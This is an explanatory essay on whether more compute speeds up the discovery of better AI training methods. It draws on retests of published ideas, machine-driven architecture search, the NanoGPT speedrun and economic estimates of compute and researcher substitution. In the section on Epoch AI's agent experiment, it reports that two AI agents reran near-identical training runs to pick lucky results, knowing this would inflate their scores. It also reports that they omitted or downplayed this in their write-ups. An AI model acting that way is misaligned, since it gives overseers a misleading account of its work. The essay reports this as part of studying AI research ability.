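Forethought thinks the study may understate the effect. The study's team assigned a fixed twofold saving in compute to mixture-of-experts designs, in which each word passes through only part of the network. Two later studies put the saving at 7 and 20 times, and both found that it increases with compute.

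### Doubts about the projection

The team never trained an LSTM close to the size of a 2023 model. Epoch AI notes that the first version of the study used experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to estimate gains at 10²³. Small errors in the curves can greatly change an estimate extrapolated that far. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller than the team measured, the total gain could be from 485 to 35,860 times. The two big ideas still account for most of the gain in either case.

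The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at every size and much less time on large LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study's warning against trusting small tests also applies to its own final experiments, which were limited to three days on eight older chips.

It also left out most of the work on training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the measured progress, partly because models kept improving in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Ideas that help only when training uses more compute cannot easily explain that improvement.

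### Whether bigger machines make such ideas easier to find

So far the study mainly shows that a known method works better on a larger machine. Forethought argues that compute also helps people discover such methods, because a scale-dependent improvement beats the old method by a wider margin as machines grow, until even a clumsy version is clearly better. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a badly built one might still have been 100 times better than an LSTM, and its inventors could hardly have missed that. Larger tests therefore raise Bob's hit rate because he overlooks fewer good ideas.

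Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes the related claim that the improvements which help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The Chinchilla recipe fits this claim well. The transformer does not, because only three of the 27 ideas in Barnett's table that needed training runs took less compute to introduce than it did. The claim holds for the transformer only if the compute needed to find it includes all the later work that showed how well it scaled.

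An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives another possible explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers found methods that suit large machines because they expected to have them. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, they might have put the same effort into methods for small machines, and 155-fold would then underestimate what they could have achieved. Nobody can check this directly, but it is a good reason not to treat the fixed-compute figure as a forecast of research without new hardware.

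### How fast methods are improving now

Recent estimates of the yearly rate differ widely. Ho and colleagues' halving time means the compute needed for a given score falls about threefold a year. The 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.1 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of about four times a year.

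Studies of newer models give much higher figures. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, tracked the models released from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Epoch AI's best guess, which covers all stages of training, is a factor of ten a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

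The higher figures partly measure how quickly others can catch up with a leader, which is easier than getting there first. A company can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Such estimates usually leave out the large model's compute, although the small model could not have existed without it. Some of the fastest measured efficiency gains therefore depended on earlier models that took a lot of compute to train.

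### Algorithms that keep pace with hardware

Algorithms have also improved about as fast as hardware in fields other than language modelling. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace examined fields that included game playing, factoring large numbers and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Robin Hanson, who had criticised Moravec's graph in 1998, suggested that the two might keep pace because better hardware causes better algorithms.

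Ho and colleagues review later evidence from other fields, and some of it supports Hanson. Between 1988 and 1995, better methods made software for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, over 1,000 times faster. Faster computers made the more advanced methods practical.

Another team ran modern programs for solving logic puzzles on computers from about 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of puzzles, so better methods and better hardware had contributed about equally. The new programs ran on the old computers, as McCarthy would have expected, but programmers had developed them on faster ones.

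A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms is harder to reconcile with Hanson's idea. For problems with a million items, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families improved faster than hardware did, while many others hardly improved. Researchers in all these fields could buy the same cheaper computers, so hardware cannot be the only cause of the improvement.

Part of the match may also come from how people measure algorithms. Suppose an old way of sorting a list takes n² steps and a new one takes n × log₂ n. On a list of 1,000 items, the new method is about 100 times faster. Once computers can handle a list of a million items, the new method is about 50,000 times faster on that list, even though nobody has improved it.

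## How many promising ideas survive a fair test

Barnett's 36 ideas all came from finished models, so all of them had succeeded, and Bob's hit rate of 1 per cent was only an example. Several teams have tried to find out how often real ideas fail by retesting batches of published improvements under equal conditions. Most of the improvements shrank or disappeared. This is the most direct evidence for the view that trial and error mostly finds failures.

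### How a useless change can look like progress

Sometimes the cause is luck. A number called the seed sets the model's random starting values and the order of the training examples. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model with three different seeds. The three resulting models averaged 48.15, 48.20 and 48.53 per cent on a set of 12 tests. Someone who got 48.15 from the old method and 48.53 after adding a useless change would report a gain of 0.38 percentage points.

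A badly tuned baseline can make a new method look much better than it is. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked at papers on optimizers, the rules for adjusting a network's numbers during training. Several papers had copied the baseline's learning rate, a setting chosen by hand that controls the size of each adjustment, from the recipe for GPT-3. Many of the papers claimed that their new methods doubled training speed, but choosing a better learning rate made the baseline train a small model up to twice as fast.

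Researchers also tend to tune their own method more than the baseline. Suppose they try 25 settings for the new method and one for the baseline, and none of the settings makes a real difference. They are then comparing the best of 25 random scores with a single random score. The best of 25 lies about two standard deviations above the average, or about 0.4 points for the model that Zhao and colleagues trained.

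False alarms make up a larger share of apparent improvements when good ideas are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ideas are good, a test detects 80 per cent of the good ones, and 5 per cent of the useless ones pass by luck. Then 40 good ideas and about 48 useless ones pass, so fewer than half of the apparent improvements are real. If uneven tuning lets 20 per cent of the useless ideas pass, the real share falls to about 17 per cent.

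With ten times the hardware, a careless researcher can collect ten times as many false improvements. Repeating every successful test with a new seed removes most of them and uses only a little of the hardware. In the example with 48 useless ideas, this takes fewer than 100 extra runs and leaves about 32 good ideas and two or three useless ones. New seeds do not correct a badly tuned baseline, though, and tuning it properly takes many more runs.

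### Early retests, 2017 to 2021

By 2017 researchers had proposed several replacements for the LSTM, then the usual neural network for language. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an automatic program to find good settings for the LSTM and two newer designs. With all three tuned, the LSTM beat both newer designs on two standard tests.

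One of those newer designs had come from neural architecture search, in which a program assembles networks from a predefined set of parts, trains them and uses the results to decide what to try next. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) compared ENAS, a leading program of this kind, with choosing networks at random and stopping the weak ones early. Random choice did at least as well on both benchmarks, one for language and one for images, so ENAS gained no measurable advantage from learning from earlier trials. Random choice probably worked well because people had already chosen sensible parts. A fast machine could find good combinations of them with little guidance, but its search was limited to the parts people had supplied.

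Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger retest at Google in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They built 51 variants of the transformer in one program, gave nearly all of them the same settings, and trained each on about 34 billion word fragments. Only 15 finished with a lower error than the baseline, and eight of those used more adjustable numbers, more calculation, or both.

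Five of the remaining seven were forms of the gated linear unit, which computes two versions of a signal and multiplies them together. The other two were a simpler way to keep signals at a steady size and a slightly deeper, narrower network. So the 51 variants included about three distinct ideas that improved the transformer without making it bigger.

Using the same settings for every variant may have been unfair to some of them. To check, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its first result, and neither matched the baseline. They also argued that a useful change should not depend on delicate tuning. But researchers had spent years finding settings that suited the ordinary transformer, so using the same settings for every variant gave it some advantage. Faulty implementations are a less likely explanation for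 the disappointing results, because the inventors of six techniques checked the new versions and all approved them.

The few ideas that survived were still valuable. By 2026 one of the gated units was so standard that Zhao and colleagues included it in their baseline. Even when few ideas work, researchers make steady progress if they keep the ones that do, and each addition makes the baseline harder for the next idea to beat.

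### Optimizers that were supposed to be twice as fast

Wen and colleagues compared ten optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice for language models. They tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the error, and cycled through the settings until no change helped. They repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of training text.

None of the ten optimizers came close to doubling the speed of a well-tuned AdamW, and the best was 1.4 times as fast. The leading optimizers' speedup shrank as models grew, from about 1.3 times on models with up to 520 million adjustable numbers to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, where these optimizers no longer improved scores on practical tests. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon, one of the best, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

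That prediction looks doubtful, because the developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, trained it with a version of Muon. Wen and colleagues made the prediction for models trained on fairly little text for their size, and they found that Muon's advantage grows with more text. The shrinkage they measured is solid evidence, but their extrapolation from it is much weaker.

Researchers can learn from the failures and partial successes in this study. All the fastest optimizers treated the network's numbers as whole tables, while the slower ones adjusted each number separately. Researchers can use that pattern to choose what to try next, which counts against the idea that each trial is close to a blind guess.

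Hardware also affected which method seemed best. In a similar retest, Semenov and colleagues found that two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to batch size, the number of examples processed at once. Semenov's team mostly used one to eight H100s, which suited small batches. Wen's team ran on the equivalent of about 12 H100s and needed large batches to use them fully.

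### Nineteen changes tested again in 2026

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent tested 19 newer changes to the transformer on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Six raised its test score by more than two standard deviations, six lowered it by more than two, and seven made no clear difference.

In 19 comparisons, about one useless change will usually pass an ordinary significance test by chance. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, and two of the six improvements passed. One of them then failed on a model with 3 billion parameters, where training broke down with all three random seeds. The other, Softpick, lets the model ignore the less relevant words completely, and it raised the average test score by 0.9 points.

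Even Softpick's gain is uncertain. With three runs each of Softpick and the baseline, the chance of a gain this large by luck is about 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one such gain by luck across 19 comparisons is about 10 per cent.

The hit rate in these retests depends heavily on the definition of success.

| Retest | What counts as a success | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Melis, Dyer and Blunsom | Beats a tuned LSTM | 0 of 2 |
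| Narang and colleagues | Lower final error than the baseline | 15 of 51 (29%) |
| Narang and colleagues | Lower error without a bigger network or more calculation | 7 of 51 (14%) |
| Wen and colleagues | Usually faster than AdamW on models up to 520 million | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Wen and colleagues | At least twice as fast as AdamW | 0 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Better test score after correcting for luck | 2 of 19 (11%) |
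| Zhao and colleagues | Also trains reliably at 3 billion | 1 of 19 (5%) |

Most of these ideas had already passed their inventors' own tests. The inventors had presumably dropped others without publishing them, so the success rate for everything researchers try is probably well below these figures. The percentages are also rough, because none of the teams drew a random sample of published ideas.

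The retests may also have rejected some good ideas. Zhao and colleagues did not tune each change separately, although Wen and colleagues had found that even similar methods can need very different settings. The order of the improvements also changed completely when Zhao and colleagues moved from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, and a combination that had looked like noise came first. Mixture-of-experts designs did well in the 2021 retest only by using many more parameters, and a test at one modest size could not show that they save more compute as models grow.

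Fair testing takes a lot of hardware. Judging by the running times Zhao and colleagues give, their retest used roughly 15,000 chip-hours, or 11 weeks on an eight-chip machine. The smaller runs alone used about twice as much compute as training GPT-2 did. Under Barnett's GPT-2 limit, people could have developed about half of the 36 successful ideas, but they could not have run this retest on 19 newer ideas.

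A check that used less computing might have missed some failures. One of the 19 changes raised the model's error at predicting words by only 2.4 per cent, but cut its score on practical tests by 16 points. Cutting runs short is also risky, because Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training. More hardware therefore helps researchers rule out bad ideas, and those with too little of it will probably publish more false improvements.

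### ASI-Arch and 1,773 machine-made designs

In older architecture searches, people defined the set of designs the program could try. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system with no such fixed set. Its language models read summaries of earlier results and research papers, propose a new network design, write the code, run the test and record the findings for the next round. An earlier version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016.

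The system worked on linear attention, a cheaper substitute for the transformer's way of comparing every word with every other. It ran 1,773 experiments on small networks with 20 million adjustable numbers, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 designs on networks 17 times as large and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five in networks with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 190 for each of the 105 designs.

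Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of discoveries grew almost in a straight line as the system ran more experiments, and conclude that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. However, a search with a constant hit rate would also produce a straight line, even if it learned nothing. If a tenth of random guesses pass a fixed standard, 1,000 guesses produce about 100 successes and 2,000 produce about 200. For progress in AI, it matters more whether the best design keeps getting better. The straight line does not show this, though Xu and colleagues also report that the leading designs did continue to improve.

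The standard was also easy to pass. About 76 per cent of the small designs beat DeltaNet, far above the success rates in the retests of published ideas. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor. But one of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points and did worse than Mamba2.

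The best design gained 1.5 points on tests the system used during its search, but only 0.25 points on six new ones. Selection during the search probably explains part of that difference. The 0.25-point gain is also about as large as the random variation between seeds that Zhao and colleagues measured on a model of similar size, although the two teams used different tests.

The finalists also processed 18 to 32 per cent less text per second than DeltaNet in training, and used about one and a half to two times as much memory. Xu and colleagues trained all the designs on the same amount of text. With equal training time, DeltaNet would have been trained on at least a fifth more text, which might have narrowed the difference.

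Some of the gains appear to be real. When the system applied its design rules to three other families of network, all three improved, by between 0.14 and 2.05 points. The best designs also took a larger share of their ideas from the system's own experiments (45 per cent, against 38 per cent for the rest, as classified by a language model). This suggests that the system learned something from its trials.

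But in the same classification, only about 7 per cent of the ideas in the best designs counted as original, and nearly half came from published papers. ASI-Arch also rejected any design whose training error was more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's, because such a result usually means that information has leaked from the answers. This precaution was sensible, but it would also have rejected a real breakthrough of that size. The system was well suited to finding modest improvements on a known approach.

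### Seventy-seven records in a speed contest

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in the least time on eight H100s. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the contest in April. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record cut the time by about 4 per cent.

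METR's analyst used an AI model to help judge how original each record was. Simple and moderately difficult changes, such as adopting a newly released software library, together made training about 21 times as fast. Deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. Grouped by origin instead, ideas taken directly from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas adapted from earlier work by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6.

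The invented ideas became more common as the contest went on. Only one of the first 20 records introduced one, but about a third of the later records did. The contestants may have run out of methods to borrow. The early exception was Muon, the optimizer that Wen and colleagues later tested. It cut training time by 21 per cent, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. Its inventors developed it on a task that took about half an hour, which is good evidence that short trials that use little compute can produce ideas that people then use in very large models.

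The list of records leaves out failed attempts, but two of the most active contestants later told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. Even so, the contest had by then reached a 33-fold improvement. METR's very uncertain estimate was that each 1 per cent of extra speed took 16 hours of human work, which comes to about 5,600 hours for the whole improvement, or roughly three years' work for one person.

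Four of the 77 records are credited to a human working with an AI agent, a system that works through a task by itself. None of the four was a deep idea, but METR points out that one would expect about the same from four recent human records picked at random. One agent noticed something people had missed, that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts preceded the four records or how much compute they used. In July, METR (2026) also warned that reports of such contributions are skewed towards successes.

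*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the company Prime Intellect, reports how much computing a search took. Two agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest in which they could change the optimizer and related settings. They used about 14,000 chip-hours on about 10,000 runs and cut the number of training steps by 2 per cent, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. In a later trial that started from 3,290 steps, the best reported result was 2,726, which Claude Fable 5 reached after almost nine days. The human record was then 2,600.

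### Finding a method that people had already found

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave agents the harder problem of inventing a new way to improve a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared each agent's result with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. They chose agents that had not seen the SDPO paper, cut them off from the internet and gave each one 3,000 GPU-hours.

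Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved only 15 per cent of SDPO's gain at equal training time, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's figure would be 35 per cent if we ignored how much its method slowed training. Sol had mostly adapted existing methods.

Both agents also created false improvements by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the luckiest results, a practice that also misleads human researchers. Transcripts show they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

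Owen and Bye then looked at newer agents that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the method, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up on a good idea after several bad results, probably because it had not got the details right.

### Where agents did better than human researchers

Agents did much better in an Anthropic experiment reported in April 2026, in which nine copies of Claude Opus worked autonomously on small Qwen models. They far outperformed human researchers, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Claude AARs Hit 0.97 PGR in Lab, Fail on Production Models* (2026). The task had a clear numerical score, and the agents reached 0.97.

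Success on small models may not carry over to large ones. The agents' winning method gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. This evidence is weak because the gentic.news article is machine-written and second-hand, but Wen and colleagues similarly found that optimizers lost much of their advantage as models got larger.

Whether a task has a clear score helps explain why agents succeed at some of these tasks and fail at others. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two projects that had no clear score, in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished research papers. The agents completed all the engineering in six days, but the papers' authors rejected both results. But a clear score is not enough for success, since Epoch AI's agents had one and did poorly.

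Room for small gains also seems to matter. A contestant in the speedrun can set a record by saving a second or two, then start from that record and look for another small saving. Each trial also takes very little compute. At the record pace of March 2026, 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for more than 15,000 runs. Epoch AI's agents started from a strong baseline and had to match a substantial advance, almost certainly with far fewer trials.

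The need for a new concept can be only part of the explanation for their failure, though it fits McCarthy's view that the field lacked ideas. The newer agents probably knew the concept and still did not match the human result. They also needed the skill to make it work and the persistence to continue after bad results. More chips would have let them try more versions of SDPO, but Fable 5.1 had already stopped trying. Fable 5 and Sol were rerunning the same experiment and keeping the best score, so more chips could also have produced a larger false improvement.

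## Statistical estimates of what compute and researchers each contribute

Economists use production functions to study whether a laboratory with a larger budget would make more progress by buying chips or by hiring people. Retests and agent experiments can't answer this question because they follow individual ideas. A production function is a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For AI research, the output is some measure of progress, and the inputs are compute and researchers' labour.

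The best-known production function, Cobb-Douglas, dates from 1928. In its simplest form it is

output = compute^a × labour^(1 − a).

The exponent a is the output elasticity of compute, the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1 per cent and labour stays the same. If a is 0.2, doubling compute raises output by 15 per cent (a factor of 2^0.2), while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74 per cent. If a is 0.45, the two gains are 37 and 46 per cent. Doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the value of a.

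### What happens when only one input grows

In a Cobb-Douglas function, each doubling of compute adds the same percentage to output, even if ten researchers already have a million chips. Bob's formula is the opposite extreme, because a faster machine adds nothing to his output once he runs out of ideas.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, neither input helps without more of the other, as in Bob's formula. When σ is 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas. A more general formula covers the whole range. If compute and labour are equally important at the start, it is

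output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The table shows the output this formula predicts for a laboratory that gets more compute but no more researchers, starting from an output of 1.

| σ | Output with 2 times the compute | With 10 times | With 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | about 6 |
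| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

If σ is below 1, the shortage of researchers keeps output below a ceiling, however much compute is added. If σ is above 1, compute can substitute for researchers, and output can grow without limit. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so the same table also applies to a laboratory that hires people but gets no more chips.

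The rows hardly differ for a doubling, which brings a gain of 33 to 46 per cent for every σ from 0.5 to 2, but they differ enormously for a hundredfold increase. A researcher who has seen only small budget changes therefore has little basis for predicting the effect of a very large increase in hardware.

### Fifty years of computers and computer scientists

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied the Cobb-Douglas function to about five decades of American data. To measure compute, they converted US businesses' annual spending on computers into operations per second at the prices of the time, and allowed for old machines going out of use. To measure labour, they counted people employed as computer scientists and systems analysts. They compared the formula's predictions with the numbers of AI papers and patents, the ratings of chess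 programs, scores on two standard tests, and their own index, which combines 8,858 task-dataset pairs.

They based the exponent a on US accounts for the research and development industry rather than fitting it to these data. Employees' pay makes up about 80 per cent of the value the industry adds, which leaves 20 per cent for capital, so they set a at 0.2. For the economy as a whole, the figure would be 0.45. This method assumes that firms divide their money sensibly, shifting it between computers and staff until another dollar spent on either would produce the same amount. In a Cobb-Douglas function, a firm that does this spends the fraction a of its budget on computers.

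The exponent of 0.2 accounts for why AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years while compute doubled about every two. In ten years compute doubles five times, which makes it 32 times as large, and 32^0.2 is 2, matching the single doubling of papers and patents.

The same arithmetic explains how Douglas and Verstyuk can call Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, the main driver of AI while giving labour an exponent four times as large. The exponent measures how much a 1 per cent increase in an input adds, but the input's total contribution over the decades also depends on how fast it grew. To contribute as much as a 32-fold increase in compute every decade, the number of researchers would have had to grow 2.4-fold, or about 9 per cent a year. Chips became cheaper much faster than universities could train people. For a funder today, though, 1 per cent more staff would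 add four times as much as 1 per cent more compute, and Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that the need for skilled researchers will grow as Moore's law slows.

This result is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. Scores on AI tests have doubled every two and a half to three years, far faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing rose, but their formula holds that share constant. They note that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computers in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. Their exponent also comes from the accounts of an industry that covers all kinds of scientific research.

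Paper counts may measure research effort rather than output. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of papers in a field to estimate the research effort in it. If this is right, the formula's fit to paper counts shows mainly that more people with more computers write more papers.

A different problem with test scores and chess ratings is that they rise when someone runs a known method on a bigger machine. Douglas and Verstyuk note that their exponent is close to those in scaling laws, which are mostly between 0.05 and 0.15, and they take the similarity as support for their model. But scaling laws are formulas for how a known kind of model improves with training compute, so the similarity could also mean that much of the 0.2 has nothing to do with finding better methods.

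### Exponents from AI research itself

In an earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) looked at individual AI projects. They analysed 136 neural networks published between 2012 and 2021 that classify photographs or locate objects in them. For each network, they estimated the compute used and how far it improved on the baselines other researchers were using at the time. To measure the team's ability, they trained a separate neural network on 49,251 papers to predict a paper's citations and the quality of its journal from its authors' earlier records.

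For the two tasks combined, the exponent was 0.15 to 0.18 for compute and 0.28 to 0.30 for ability. Doubling the compute was therefore associated with 11 to 13 per cent faster progress, and doubling the team's ability with 21 to 23 per cent. The compute exponent was about twice as high for locating objects as for classifying photographs, so it may vary a good deal between kinds of research.

Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that ability has no natural unit, which makes it hard to say what doubling it would mean. The compute figures cover only the published networks, so they leave out the compute teams used on ideas that failed. Bigger networks also tend to score higher without any new idea, and the method cannot separate that gain from the effect of better research.

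Their comparison with other sciences is more informative. American universities spend about 6 per cent of their science and engineering research money on equipment and software. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a firm doing AI research of this kind would depend on capital about five times as heavily as American science and engineering do. They think this matters because investors can pay for more machines much sooner than a country can produce more scientists.

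Ho and Whitfill estimate a much larger exponent, about 0.67, from how OpenAI split its 2024 research budget between chips and staff. At that value, doubling compute alone would raise research effort by 59 per cent. Like Douglas and Verstyuk, they reason that a sensible firm's spending on an input reflects how much the input adds. The exponents differ because Douglas and Verstyuk used the accounts of a whole industry, while Ho and Whitfill used those of a single AI company.

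The larger figure is more relevant to the leading AI companies, but it depends on those companies having correctly judged how to divide their budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that even if a company's division isn't the best one, it still shows what the company believes about the value of each input. OpenAI evidently believed that compute was worth more than half of its research budget.

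### Four companies and two opposite answers

None of these exponents shows whether compute can replace researchers, because a Cobb-Douglas function fixes σ at 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at the companies building the largest models. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

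Their method uses changes in prices. If a company divides its money sensibly, then

ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant.

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. If a company responds by using ten times as much compute per researcher, the share of its budget spent on compute stays the same, and its σ is 1. If it uses 100 times as much, that share rises, and σ is 2. If it uses only about three times as much, the share falls, and σ is about 0.5.

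Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The estimate is this high because compute per employee rose steeply at the four companies. On this estimate, compute and researchers replace each other easily. A company could make up for a shortage of chips by hiring people to design better experiments, or for a shortage of people by running more experiments and thinking less about each one.

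Whitfill and Wu then tried a model in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. This model uses research compute divided by training compute as its measure of compute. A company with equal amounts of both can run one full-size experiment, or 1,000 experiments if it can learn enough from tests a thousandth of the size. If it makes its largest model ten times as big, it needs ten times the research compute to run as many experiments as before.

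In this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula does not allow negative values, but the estimate is well within the margin of error of zero. If σ is zero, adding only researchers or only near-full-size experiments achieves nothing.

The two answers differ because one model measures compute in operations and the other in experiments, and the prices of the two moved in opposite directions. If an operation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest AI model needs 1,000 times as many operations, a full-size experiment becomes 100 times as expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout this period. Measured in operations, compute became cheaper and they bought much more of it, as they would if it could replace staff. Measured in experiments, compute became more expensive and they spent more on it, as they would if nothing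 could replace it.

### How far to trust the numbers

The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio may be badly wrong. It implies that experiments took 25 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate of 90 per cent.

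A ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year would not affect σ, but a true ratio that changed over time would be a problem. The problem is much worse for the model based on experiments, where the number of experiments is the ratio itself. By holding it at one third, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company could always run the same number of near-full-size experiments. The data therefore contain no cases of a company running more or fewer experiments, which are needed to tell whether people can replace experiments. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

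The estimate of 2.58 is based on better data, but it is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020 on, it fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the most important threshold, a σ of 1. With the equal weights used in the table, a σ of 0.89 would limit output to roughly 300, while a σ of 2.58 would set no limit.

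The companies may also have bought compute for reasons unrelated to its price. If managers learned from GPT-3 what to do with a bigger computer, as Karpathy did, they would have bought more compute per employee even at constant prices. The method would then wrongly count those purchases as evidence that compute can replace people.

Whitfill and Wu give one argument for the model based on experiments. If only the amount of compute mattered, accounting for the size of the largest training run should not have changed the estimate of σ, but it changed it completely. This suggests that the simple model leaves something out, but it does not show that the experiment-based model is right, especially with 27 observations in which compute, wages, staff and model size nearly all grew together.

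### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Which of the two estimates applies depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Most people in this debate have in mind a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In that scenario labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, the reverse of giving the same researchers better machines, but the answer depends on σ in both cases.

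The sceptics take their estimate of σ, about 0.7, from American manufacturing. Epoch AI used it to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop such an explosion. At that value, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as today.

Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He objects that the manufacturing studies typically cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and that nobody has tested the formula when the ratio changes many thousandfold. The studies also count workers without considering that they might become cleverer or think faster. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful.

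Davidson's main argument is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. He adds that researchers could stop unpromising runs earlier, design more informative tests, or work on improvements that need little training, such as better ways of prompting a finished model.

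He also finds the sceptics' ceiling implausibly low. After talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited skilled help, he thinks a limit below ten times today's speed is not credible and a limit below 30 times is doubtful. He therefore estimates that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. If that range also holds for extra hardware, giving the same researchers 100 times the compute would make them between six and ten times as productive. But the range comes from informed guesses about a situation nobody has experienced, and Forethought labels the work a rough research note.

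Sceptics can reply that the number of small experiments doesn't matter if they are too small to be informative. A more efficient method also improves the largest model, so a test that was informative last year may be too small now. Eth and Davidson (2025) concede in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if the best models were the size of a future GPT-12, people might learn little from experiments the size of GPT-3.

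One of Davidson's two answers is that researchers may be able to draw conclusions from smaller and smaller tests. Eth and Davidson cite GPT-4, some of whose properties OpenAI accurately predicted from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI was predicting how a known method would perform at a larger size. Comparing new methods at small sizes is less reliable, as Wen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found in their retests.

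His other answer is historical. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-full-size experiments. If the number of such experiments limited algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed, but Davidson says it did not.

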